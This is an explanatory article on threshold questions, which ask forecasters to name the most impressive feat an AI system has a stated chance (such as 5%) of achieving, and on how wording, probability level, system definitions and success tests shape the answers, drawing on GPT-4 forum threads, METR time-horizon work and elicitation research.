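# Forecasting AI capabilities by naming feats at a stated probability, and how wording changes the answers

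## What a threshold question asks

A threshold question states a probability and asks the respondent to name a capability that an AI system has that probability of reaching. Most forecasting questions instead name an event and ask for its probability or date. Threshold questions grew out of discussions on internet forums, and nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on them. Evidence about the effects of their wording must therefore come from related work, mainly surveys of AI experts and research on the psychology of probability judgment.

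The clearest example is *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, which a user named bayesed posted on August 26, 2022, on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, the successor to its language model GPT-3, and outsiders knew almost nothing about its size or design. Bayesed asked readers for the most impressive thing they believed GPT-4 had "around 5% chance of being capable of doing". This reversed a question about failures from six days earlier, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, which had a forerunner at a 2017 conference.

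bayesed used "impressive" to mean things like "economically useful", "comparable to or better than human experts" or "jaw-droppingly creative". Being surprising was not enough, so GPT-4 reversing a long text "would be surprising but not impressive".

Respondents should adjust the task until they give it a 5% chance, making it more impressive if it seems too likely and more modest if it seems too unlikely. If they found this too restrictive, bayesed let them choose any task and any probability between 1% and 10%.

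One respondent answered "Getting grandmaster rating on Codeforces", which is among the top ranks on that programming contest site. Another chose their own probability, putting 2% on GPT-4 doing the job of Wolfram Alpha with the same style of inputs and outputs. Wolfram Alpha is a web service that computes answers to typed questions.

### Two quantities given, one asked for

Every capability forecast contains a capability, a date or named system, and a probability. A question fixes two of these, and the forecaster supplies the third. Bayesed fixed the system and the probability. Carlini's (2023) online forecasting game fixes the system (GPT-4 at launch) and a specific task, and the player enters a probability between 0 and 1. Expert surveys on AI usually fix the capability and either the year or the probability.

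Four months later, the Codeforces respondent had changed their opinion and was 95% sure that no model would reach grandmaster in 2023. That leaves a 5% chance that some model would, and this forecast fits all three forms.

| Given | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date and probability | What is the most impressive thing that some AI model has a 5% chance of doing by the end of 2023? | Reaching grandmaster rating on Codeforces |
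| Capability and date | How likely is it that some AI model reaches grandmaster rating on Codeforces by the end of 2023? | 5% |
| Capability and probability | By what date does the chance that some AI model has reached grandmaster rating on Codeforces come to 5%? | The end of 2023 |

Only the question that asks for a capability is a threshold question. That question and the one that asks for a date both state the 5%, so both use fixed-probability framing. The question that asks for the probability uses fixed-year framing.

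The three versions express one belief, but in the threshold version, "Grandmaster on Codeforces" is the right answer only if nothing more impressive also has a 5% chance. A person can hold a firm view about programming contests without having checked that. The forecast also depends on whether the question specifies a system or a date. The original question covered only GPT-4, while the revised forecast covered every model in 2023, so the later 5% applies to a different event.

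### The answer as a quantile

*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes the same structure in decision analysis, where interviewers ask experts about uncertain numbers. In one example, an expert gives a probability of 0.65 that demand for a product will not exceed 35,000 machines. The interviewer can get this answer by naming 35,000 machines and asking for the probability, which the manual calls a P-method, or by naming 65% and asking for the number of machines, a V-method (V for value). In a PV-method, the expert supplies both, for instance by drawing the whole probability curve.

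A quantile ("fractile" in the manual) is the value that belongs to a given probability. Bayesed's main question is a V-method that uses tasks instead of numbers of machines. The option to choose both the task and the probability makes it a PV-method.

In symbols, let d be the difficulty of a task and F(d) the respondent's probability that the system can do a task of that difficulty. Harder tasks are less likely to be within reach, so F falls as d rises. The answer to the question is the d at which

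F(d) = 0.05.

Suppose also that a system that can do a task can do every easier task. Then the system has a ceiling, D, and F(d) is the probability that D is at least d. The answer is the 95th percentile of the respondent's beliefs about D, meaning the respondent is 95% sure that the ceiling is lower than the answer.

One respondent in the thread started this search by giving a chance of 50% or more that GPT-4 would be accurate enough for self-taught learners with basic prompting skills to pick up new skills from it. To get down to 5%, they proposed a middling professional tutor for most undergraduate topics, able to probe a student's understanding, correct specific mistakes and choose suitable exercises. On reflection, that seemed more like 10–20%, so they added "nontrivial brainstorming advice on graduate-level research questions" and thought this might bring the chance to 5%.

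These are three readings of F. They fall partly because the respondent built the later tasks by adding requirements, and a system that has to tutor and also advise on research can never be likelier than one that only has to tutor. Adding requirements is a safe way to move down the curve because it doesn't depend on a general theory of which tasks are hard.

Searching for a value that matches a stated probability is also laborious, and Stael von Holstein and Matheson thought this a weakness of V-methods, which fix the probability and ask for the value. Their favorite tool was a probability wheel, a disk with two colored sectors whose sizes the interviewer can adjust. They found the wheel generally less effective when the probability was fixed, because the subject has to judge one event after another until one matches. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, a 2008 experiment, found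 that fixing the value gave slightly but consistently better results than fixing the probability, on accuracy among other measures, and that most participants preferred it. Both works deal with numerical quantities, but a fairly natural inference is that the search gets harder still when respondents have to invent the tasks themselves.

### Whether tasks lie on one scale

F(d) makes sense only if tasks can be ordered by difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the evaluation nonprofit METR, tries to do this by rating tasks by how long skilled people take to finish them. It defines a model's "X% time horizon" as the length of task the model completes about X% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) writes the definition in a form close to the threshold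 question. If p(t) is a system's success rate on tasks that take people time t, and p falls as t rises, the q-time horizon is the t at which p(t) = q.

METR's p(t) is an existing system's success rate, estimated from repeated runs, whereas F(d) is one person's degree of belief about a system they may never have seen. Still, the measured curve gives a rough idea of how far 5% can lie from 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending their logistic curve to 5% gives a horizon roughly 19 to 45 times as long as the 50% horizon. This range is extrapolated, not measured, and a forecaster's own F may be much steeper or flatter.

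Even for software, the single scale holds up only partly. Kwa and colleagues report that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. But tasks that took humans the same time varied widely in difficulty for the models. Human time also depended on who did the work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues.

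Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time by ten. This suggests that if a respondent's F is nearly flat around 5%, a tiny shift in confidence changes their answer to a threshold question a lot, and two quite different tasks may be equally honest answers.

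Feats are harder to rank by difficulty when they come from different kinds of work. *gpt-4 prediction*, an essay from before GPT-4's release, argued that capabilities emerge in an order with little apparent relation to how hard the tasks seem to people. GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to become a highly skilled translator, and it could not understand Morse code. Commenters on bayesed's question also disagreed about the order. One, with a background in mathematics, guessed that dominating humanity would be easier for an AI than solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Another replied that people used to talk that way about chess and Go.

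The difficulty remains as systems improve. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure" in its full title. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the result. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who wants to place such a system on a single scale has to decide which of these results determines its position.

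A threshold question requires less of its scale than many claims about AI progress do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one more unit is always the same amount of improvement. Statements such as "this model was a big leap" depend on such a scale. Finding the task at 5% depends only on the order of the tasks, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the same task at the 5% point. Lewis's objection would, however, rule out saying that one respondent's answer is twice as impressive as another's.

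When tasks can't be ordered even roughly by difficulty, bayesed's wording is better read as a request for the most impressive task with at least a 5% chance. The respondent then needs only a probability for each task and a ranking by impressiveness. This also explains why bayesed had to exclude surprising feats. Reversing a long text might have had a low probability in 2022, but it ranked low on impressiveness, so it would have been a poor answer even at exactly 5%. Under this reading, two people's answers are comparable only if they rank the tasks' impressiveness in roughly the same way.

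### Calibration, resolution and framing effects

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If well-calibrated forecasters name a hundred capabilities at 5% each, about five should be achieved. Stael von Holstein and Matheson illustrate poor calibration with a subject who assigns a probability of 0.20 to events that happen about 35% of the time. In a threshold question, the questioner sets the probability and the respondent names the feats, so poor calibration shows up in the choice of feats. At 5%, a respondent who keeps naming feats that are too modest will see far more than one in twenty achieved. A single success is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen.

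*Resolution* means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether a forecast came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets such a rule for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is notoriously hard to define. It gives its expert panel a written definition and counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. Codeforces ratings make the grandmaster answer fairly easy to resolve, but an answer that relied on "jaw-droppingly creative" would need someone to name a judge.

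A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by wording that should not change the belief being reported. Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that an interviewer who asks an expert for a figure in millions of dollars, when the true figure is probably in billions, will usually get an underestimate. The unit lowers the answer without changing what the expert knows.

### What the format is for

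A threshold question makes people state the limit of what they think is possible. Someone who says "GPT-4 might be able to translate well" has committed to little. One respondent in the thread named translation, then edited the answer after realizing that the feat as first worded was far more than 5% likely. The new version required GPT-4 to match the best existing systems in every language, without extra training for the task. Without the 5% figure to check against, the respondent would probably have left the weaker claim unchanged.

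The format can also bring up capabilities that the questioner had not thought of. Carlini's game can reveal players' beliefs only about the tasks Carlini chose. Bayesed supplied no list, and the replies included writing novels to fit any scenario a reader chose and frightening the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky into cutting his expected time to disaster by at least 75%. But because each respondent forecasts a different event, there is no obvious way to average the answers, such as a forecast about a tutor and one about a programming contest.

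An open question like this also depends on respondents keeping to the stated probability. One person wrote only that it would be useful if GPT-4 could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Other readers voted to disagree, and the commenter asked why, since the sentence was hardly false. Someone explained that, as a reply to this question, the sentence implied GPT-4 could plausibly solve alignment.

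## Setting the difficulty, the probability level and the test of success

Respondents to bayesed's question have to adjust a task until its probability is 5%, which can be difficult. For tasks that start below 5%, bayesed gave only tentative advice in *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, because "things can get a bit crazy" in that range.

The last step of the tutoring answer, which added advice on graduate research, implies a conditional probability that the respondent never wrote down. To get from 10–20% to 5%, a GPT-4 that can already tutor must have only a 25–50% chance of also giving good research advice. A reader might doubt this and think that a model able to diagnose a student's misunderstandings would have an 80% chance of helping with research too. The combined task would then have a probability of 8–16% and would need to be made harder again.

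The edited translation answer requires a very good result and rules out fine-tuning, which is extra training for the task. Both conditions lower the probability, but two answers are hard to compare unless readers know how much help, such as fine-tuning, each one allows.

### Conditions that don't make the feat more impressive

A forecaster can reach 5% without finding a more impressive task. Suppose someone gives GPT-4 a 15% chance of being a competent tutor, then adds the requirement that it explain everything in rhyming verse. If a competent tutor has a one-in-three chance of managing the verse, the probability drops to 5%, but students are no better off.

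A long list has the same effect. If GPT-4 has an independent 55% chance of succeeding at each of five tasks, it has about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of succeeding at all five. A respondent who lists these tasks has named only things that GPT-4 will probably be able to do, none of them near the limit of what seems possible.

Even the 5% is doubtful, because an improvement in a language model usually helps with many tasks at once. If all five tasks succeeded or failed together, the chance of completing the whole list would be 55%, eleven times the stated probability.

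Respondents can catch padding by removing each condition in turn. If the task is just as useful or creative without a condition, that condition only lowered the probability, and the respondent should look for a harder task. But a task that looks harder isn't always less likely. *gpt-4 prediction* pointed out that GPT-3 became a skilled translator before it learned fairly simple arithmetic. A respondent who had switched from arithmetic to translation to lower the probability would have raised it.

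Some conditions depend on people more than on the AI system. When a respondent suggested that GPT-4 might scare Eliezer Yudkowsky into cutting his expected time to disaster by at least 75%, another reader thought this would be easy, because Yudkowsky seemed to treat every small advance as a big deal. The first replied that nobody can make such cuts often, since a few of them would leave almost no time. The argument went on for several comments and focused on Yudkowsky's habits of mind, with hardly any discussion of GPT-4's abilities.

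### Stopping too soon

A respondent may also adjust in the right direction but stop too early. Suppose anything between 2% and 12% feels like "about 5%" to someone. If they start with an easy task and make it harder, they enter this range at 12% and may stop there. If they start with something miraculous and make it easier, they may stop at 2%. The two starting points would then lead them to quite different answers to the same question.

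Psychologists have studied this pattern with numbers. *Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a value the person considered earlier, and one explanation is that people adjust from this value but not far enough. *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) describes the idea that people test an estimate, move it if it seems to need changing, and stop once it is "good enough". Since most people find a wide range of values plausible, they tend to stop on the side of that range closer to the earlier value.

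The source of the starting value may matter. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, knowing that this is too high, and work down. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich found that people adjust from starting values they produce themselves and know to be close but wrong, and that they tend not to adjust far enough. Uncertain values supplied by someone else did not prompt the same kind of adjustment. Respondents to a threshold question usually think of their own first task, so their situation seems closer to the vodka example.

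*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on part of this explanation. The researchers reasoned that if people move away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. They ran four studies with 898 participants in total and published their plans in advance. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either about half or twice the true length. High hints raised the estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometers. People with a time limit finished in about half the time, but the hints did not affect them significantly more. The other three studies also found no effect of time, and in two of them, which used unusual ways of answering, anchoring largely disappeared.

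This is weaker evidence about threshold questions than it may seem, because the experimenters supplied all the anchors, and in the river study the people with a time limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the present version of the model but still consider adjustment models the most promising approach. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers another explanation, that people avoid estimates that feel extreme. If so, respondents might stop before they reach the task they really think has a 5% chance, because naming it feels outlandish.

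Whatever the cause, there is little reason to think that giving respondents more time would fix the problem. Changing the first value they see looks more promising. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested the effect of a starting value by asking people on training courses about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. About half gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded 2 million. The others answered in the opposite order. On average, those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions.

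SHELF, a procedure for interviewing experts that O'Hagan helped develop, deals with this by first asking experts for a lower and an upper limit, outside which they would find the true value very surprising. They choose a middle value only afterwards, so that the pull of the two limits should roughly cancel out. The facilitator also asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside their limits. If they could believe it, they should widen the limits.

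For a threshold question, respondents could similarly write down one task they expect the system to manage and another they would hardly believe even if they read about it, then search between the two. Since a task with a 5% chance lies much closer to the unbelievable task than to the expected one, the pulls toward the two tasks probably wouldn't cancel as neatly as they do for a middle value, but respondents would at least have considered both ends.

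### Which probability to state

Respondents could choose a probability within the 1–10% that bayesed allowed, or give a range such as 5–10% if they found a single figure hard to estimate. A lower probability takes respondents further from familiar tasks and makes their forecasts harder to check. The table gives a rough idea of both effects.

| Stated probability | Length of task at this success rate, compared with 50% | Calibrated answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
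|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3–4 times as long | 11 |
| 10% | 9–17 times | 29 |
| 5% | 19–45 times | 59 |
| 1% | 99–380 times | 299 |

The lengths extrapolate Kwa and colleagues' curve for existing models, so they are only a rough guide to beliefs about an unreleased one. They suggest why things "get a bit crazy" near 1%, where a small change in the curve changes the answer a lot. The last column assumes that the answers succeed or fail independently. Answers about a single model don't, because many could come true together if the model is unexpectedly strong, so even more answers may be needed.

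People also have trouble telling small probabilities apart. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a journey that Google Maps put at 33 minutes. One group first gave a time that they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and the other gave a time that they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. When each group then answered the other version, participants gave longer times for "almost sure" and shorter times for 95% than they had given at first.

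The 95% version has the same form as a 5% threshold question, except that the answer is a number of minutes instead of a task. O'Hagan's exercise suggests that two separate groups, one given a threshold question at 5% and the other at 1%, might give nearly the same answers, while a person who answered both would probably name a harder task at 1%. This is an inference from one small sample, and O'Hagan hoped to repeat the exercise.

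There is also evidence that people make their intervals too narrow. O'Hagan notes that in some studies as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. This may be partly because researchers pick quantities with surprising answers. But if the same happens with capabilities, respondents asked for feats with a 5% probability will name ones that are too modest.

Some interviewers therefore avoid asking about extreme probabilities. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a project that collected judgments from clinicians and policy experts, used 80% intervals because people are typically less overconfident when giving them. An 80% interval usually leaves a 10% probability on each side, so its upper end corresponds to a threshold question at 10%.

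Better context may help respondents at lower probability levels. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical facility and compared it with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, particularly comparison scenarios at known points on the scale. A questioner who wants answers at 1% could therefore show respondents a few familiar events with chances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

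Fine distinctions between probabilities can still be useful. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to coarser categories, such as those intelligence analysts use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the original numbers contained information that rounding removed. But the tournament forecasters made many predictions, on average 76 days before the question closed. Someone who names a single feat for an unreleased model has had no such practice. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about a tournament on long-term risks, a member of the team behind the post wrote that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied".

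For respondents without forecasting experience, 10% therefore seems safer than 5%, and 1% seems hard to justify without comparison events. Forecasts at 25% are easier to check, but using that level changes the question, because a feat with a one-in-four chance is close to what people already expect, while "most impressive thing it could plausibly do" suggests something less likely.

Respondents may also be able to reach a low probability without judging one directly. SHELF's quartile method asks experts for a middle value, then for the value that splits the upper half into two equally likely parts. For tasks, respondents would first name one that the model is as likely as not to manage. They would then suppose that it can do this, and name a harder version that it is again as likely as not to manage. That version has a 25% chance. Two more steps would give versions with chances of 12.5% and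 6.25%, the last of which is close enough to bayesed's 5%.

This works only if each version includes everything in the one before. Errors also compound: four steps end at 13% if the respondent's "as likely as not" really means 60%, and at 2.6% if it means 40%. Still, people may find it easier to judge even chances at each step than to decide whether something has a 5% or a 2% chance.

### Answers without a shared probability

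The question *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* stated no probability. Many respondents supplied their own, some as percentages and some as odds.

| What GPT-4 would fail to do | Respondent's confidence | Chance left for success |
|---|---|---|
| Help someone create a Facebook account as well as a knowledgeable person could | 55% | 45% |
| Reverse short strings of English text | 65% | 35% |
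| Write limericks on arbitrary topics that reliably rhyme and scan | 4:1, or 80% | 20% |
| Play a new board game as well as an average human beginner | about 90% | about 10% |
| Beat the respondent, a self-described bad player, at chess | 12:1, or 92% | 8% |
| Solve a maze drawn in text characters | 30:1, or 97% | 3% |
| Run with reasonable speed on a typical home gaming computer | above 99% | below 1% |

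We can't tell from these answers who expected the most from GPT-4, because people chose different levels of confidence at which to name a failure. The person who was 65% sure that it would fail to reverse strings may have been 97% sure that it would fail at mazes, and so may have agreed entirely with the person who named mazes.

One reader liked another answer, that GPT-4 would fail to multiply five-digit numbers, because the task really was unimpressive, whereas most of the other suggestions would have impressed them. They wrote that this was also why their own confidence that GPT-4 would fail was fairly close to 50%. A respondent can name a very modest task and be unsure that the model will fail, or name a harder one and be nearly certain. Stating a probability in the question settles this choice for every respondent.

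Bayesed's option of 1–10% makes the answers a little harder to compare. The respondent who gave 2% to GPT-4 doing the work of Wolfram Alpha might have named something easier at 5%, but the answer doesn't show what. Asking everyone for a task at the same probability level, with the option of adding a second task at another level, would keep the answers comparable.

### Which system counts

One respondent was 90% sure that GPT-4 would fail if asked for today's date. Another reader objected that Google's LaMDA, an earlier language model, could already search the live web, which easily turns up the date. The respondent lowered this to 80%. Someone else found such additions uninteresting, since software has always been able to look up the date. OpenAI apparently ended up putting the date into the text that the model receives before the user's question, and the respondent conceded.

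The forecast had depended on how OpenAI would package the model. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the packaging should count, because nobody had decided beforehand whether "GPT-4" meant the language model alone or the whole product.

Even the model's name needs a definition. In *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a similar thread from 2021, one person complained that a project that did not exist could do whatever people imagined. Another replied by defining GPT-4 as a model released on OpenAI's website before the end of 2022, with "GPT" in its name and at least ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this definition would have excluded it. The definition also relied on the parameter count, which a company may keep secret.

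A year later, the board-game forecaster handled this better by counting any model that OpenAI presented as GPT-4 or that was clearly GPT-3's successor, regardless of size, if it appeared within two years. This still didn't settle whether later versions counted. Carlini settled that by using GPT-4 as it was at launch, which matters because companies keep updating their products.

Training for the particular task can also change the answer. The board-game forecaster ruled out such training, for instance on tens of thousands of invented board games with written explanations and sample play. The forecaster who wrote about helping with a Facebook account allowed any fine-tuning that did not explicitly explain how to do the task. In the 2021 thread, a participant who had discussed whether GPT-4 could multiply large numbers became less sure after realizing how easily a company could generate correct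 arithmetic examples for training.

Tools can make a difficult task trivial. The forecaster who chose multiplication wrote that the forecast would "obviously be wrong" if GPT-4 included the ability to run programs, and the forecaster who chose string reversal said much the same. Both were thinking of a language model working alone. The question should allow tools if the aim is to find out how useful a product will be, and exclude them if the aim is to find out what a language model has learned. Respondents need to know which rule applies before they pick a task, because tools make some feats much more likely and don't affect others.

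### What counts as success

A participant in the 2021 thread remarked that a lot depended on the phrase "the right prompt", since nobody could know whether they had found it. After GPT-4's release, a reader got it to multiply 12,345 by 13,579 correctly with three prompts. The reader supplied the method, telling the model to multiply one digit at a time, check the results, add the right number of zeros and then sum the parts one by one.

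The respondent who gave odds on chess and mazes also said what would count as success. For chess, GPT-4 would succeed if somebody could find a "non-cheaty" program that turned the game so far into a prompt and the model's output into a move. For mazes, the respondent would accept a program that ran GPT-4 many times, as long as the logic for solving the maze was in GPT-4 and not in the program around it. This is a sensible rule, but "somebody can find" sets no limit on the search, so a failure today proves little if someone else might find a better program next year.

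The most detailed argument about success in the 2021 thread began with a prediction that GPT-4 would not know whether its own answers were useful. Another participant suggested an easier test. Suppose someone throws a ball from a 500-meter building, once with wind and once without. Which ball hits the ground first, "on average, after 1000 questions"? When the first person asked what the quoted phrase meant, the other said they would ask GPT-4 the same question 1,000 times and have people count the correct answers, with more than 95% counting as success.

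The first person didn't think this would be useful and proposed a different test. GPT-4 would learn the content of school science textbooks but not the end-of-chapter questions. The person predicted that it would then answer no more than 50% of those questions correctly. The tester would take the first response that looked like a solution and could discard at most three obviously nonsensical ones per question. For questions that required putting ideas together, the person predicted a score of 1% and was willing to bet on less than 10%.

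Asking a model one question 1,000 times measures how reliably it answers that question, while the textbook test measures how many different questions it can answer. A model that always got the same half of the textbook right and the other half wrong would score 50% on the book, but either 100% or zero on 1,000 repetitions of a single question. "GPT-4 can do school physics" could refer to performance on either test.

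A model's score is more likely to be close to its true success rate when the test has more trials. With 1,000 independent trials, a model with a true success rate of 95% will usually score within about 1.4 percentage points of it. With 20 trials, the margin is closer to 10 points. Even with 1,000 trials, a model whose true rate is exactly 95% has only about an even chance of scoring above 95%, so the pass mark should not be set exactly at the success rate the forecaster has in mind.

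A demand for perfection is much stricter than it sounds. Another test in the thread required GPT-4 to suggest a legal next move in each of 1,000 random chess games. A model with a 99.9% chance of suggesting a legal move in each game would pass only 37% of the time. Respondents trying to name a task with a 5% chance of success can easily lower the probability by adding "always" or "every", but they then end up forecasting whether the model will make an occasional mistake.

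When one success is enough, allowing more attempts makes success more likely. One respondent in the 2022 failures thread was 95% sure that GPT-4's ideas for improving itself would "always" strike an AI researcher as very unlikely to work. A critic pointed out that, with enough suggestions, one was bound to be good. The respondent explained that "always" meant ten out of ten, and that a model with fewer than one valuable idea in 200 would not be worth using. At a rate of one in 200, ten independent ideas have a 5% chance of including a good one, and 1,000 have a 99% chance.

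A model's success rate needs to stay separate from the forecaster's stated probability. "GPT-4 has a 5% chance of being able to prove this theorem" expresses someone's uncertainty. "GPT-4 proves theorems like this 5% of the time" describes a model that probably succeeds at least once in 14 independent attempts. A respondent who confuses the two when asked for a feat at 5% will name one that the model is very likely to manage occasionally.

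The test also needs a deadline. People keep discovering what a model can do after its release, so without a deadline, a forecast that the model will fail can never be fully confirmed. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of GPT-4's capabilities when it came out. One forecaster in the failures thread limited a prediction to the three months after GPT-4's release.

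Expert surveys on AI handle much of this by asking about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible. It defined a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could get AI to do it in under a year, and it instructed respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to.

This definition allows a lab to train a new model, write special software and spend a lot of money, unless the task description rules these out. A feat with a 5% chance of being feasible in this sense may be far more impressive than one with a 5% chance of being within reach of a particular model on its release day. The definition suits questions about the state of the technology, and a forecast isn't marked wrong just because no company saw a market for the result. But if no lab tries the feat, there may be no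 way to find out whether one could have succeeded.

Respondents may also overlook such instructions. The survey's questions about machines outperforming human workers included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but Grace and colleagues suspect that some people answered the question about automating all occupations as if it required companies to adopt the technology. Someone writing a threshold question would do well to put the definition next to the answer space and ask respondents to describe the test their task would have to pass.

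### A question written out

"What's the most impressive thing GPT-4 could plausibly do?" leaves nearly all of this open. A version for August 2022 that covers only the language model, without tools, might look like this:

> Name the most impressive task that you think GPT-4 has a 5% chance of being able to do. "Impressive" means economically useful, as good as a human expert's work, or highly creative. Being surprising is not enough. "GPT-4" means the launch version of the first model that OpenAI makes publicly available under that name. If there is none by August 31, 2024, the question is void. The model may not use the web, run programs or use other software, and nobody may fine-tune it for the task. GPT-4 can do the task if it succeeds on at least 80 of 100 new examples within 90 days of its release. Someone other than you will choose the examples. The tester may try out prompts on 20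 separate practice examples, then must use one prompt for all 100. The prompt may describe the task but not explain how to solve it. Only the first response to each example counts. For a task that can only be done once, such as proving an unproved theorem, the tester gets 100 attempts and one success is enough. Before you answer, write down a task that you think GPT-4 has a 50% chance of being able to do, and one that you would find it hard to believe it had done. Look for your answer between them. Remove any condition that makes success less likely without making the task more impressive. Then describe what a successful result looks like and who should judge it.

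## Asking for the greatest possible success or the smallest likely failure

Bayesed's question about GPT-4's best possible feat derives from a question about failure that Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a conference panel of well-known AI researchers in early 2017. Most of the panelists had been agreeing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were "very confident cannot be done in the next two years".

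By Yudkowsky's account, nobody spoke at first, and then two panelists answered, more tentatively than they had talked about AGI. One named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gets half of these right, and the best recent result was in the 50–60% range. The panelist felt "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years.

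Yudkowsky thought the panelists had been saying what was expected of people in their position until the question made them try, for the first time that day, to predict progress in the field. Most then realized, to their credit, that they couldn't say much. He reasoned that anyone who can tell what AI research won't achieve in ten years should easily be able to name weaker things it won't achieve in two. Since the panelists had no such list ready, he concluded that nobody had thought through the confident talk about distant AGI.

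### What happened to the two tasks

Both forecasts were correct, one of them narrowly. The first better-than-chance score on the original 285 Winograd sentences was 57.1%, in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). The two years ended in early 2019. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports later scores of 72.5% in May 2019, 89.0% on a related test in June and 90.1% in November. The forecast would have failed if the panelist had said three years instead of two.

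Later in 2017, Yudkowsky thought the panelist might already be nervous, because a paper from around the time of the conference had reported 70%. Kocijan and colleagues don't include that paper in their timeline, and they credit Kocijan's own later system with being the first to do much better than chance. The 70% probably came from a different or easier selection of sentences.

The dishwasher forecast came true years before its deadline. Ngo (2026) reported in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that the robotics company Figure released a dishwasher demonstration on January 27, 2026. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot unloading and reloading the machine in a four-minute run without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts.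 It also notes that the dishes were plastic, which makes them a weak test of whether a robot breaks things.

In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote a much stricter version of the task in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. The robot had to wash the dishes, take them out and stack them in a cabinet, with an error rate below 1% and in less than 120% of the time a person needs. They ruled out any video without malfunction rates, so Figure's demonstration would not have counted.

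### Other explanations for the silence

Two correct answers are only weak evidence against the view that the panelists had no idea how AI would progress, since two people who each had a 70% chance of being right would both be right about half the time.

The panelists may also have stayed silent out of caution. They were speaking in public, and people would have remembered a wrong answer. Yudkowsky mentioned another reason to be careful, which was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present and might have had the company do whatever they named. Barnett, who had far more time to prepare than the panelists and was willing to stake money, still found good concrete bets about AI timelines "really damn hard" to come up with.

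A person can also be confident about a distant limit without knowing where the near one is. The parents of a newborn are sure that the child won't be reading novels in two years, but they may hesitate if someone asks for the least impressive thing the child won't be doing. The panelists' view that AGI is decades away already gave them one two-year prediction, that AGI won't arrive by then. To find an unimpressive example, they would have had to compare many tasks close to the limit of what AI could do, on the spot and in front of colleagues. Their silence is decent evidence that they hadn't thought about that limit, but weaker evidence that their view of AGI was baseless.

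### The two GPT-4 threads

In August 2022, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* asked Yudkowsky's question about a single model, and *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?* asked the reverse. Proposed successes included a grandmaster rating in competitive programming, and proposed failures included not knowing today's date. One person in the failure thread was more than 60% sure that GPT-4 could not reliably count how often a word appears in a sentence, and added that their daughter could probably count ten things at age two.

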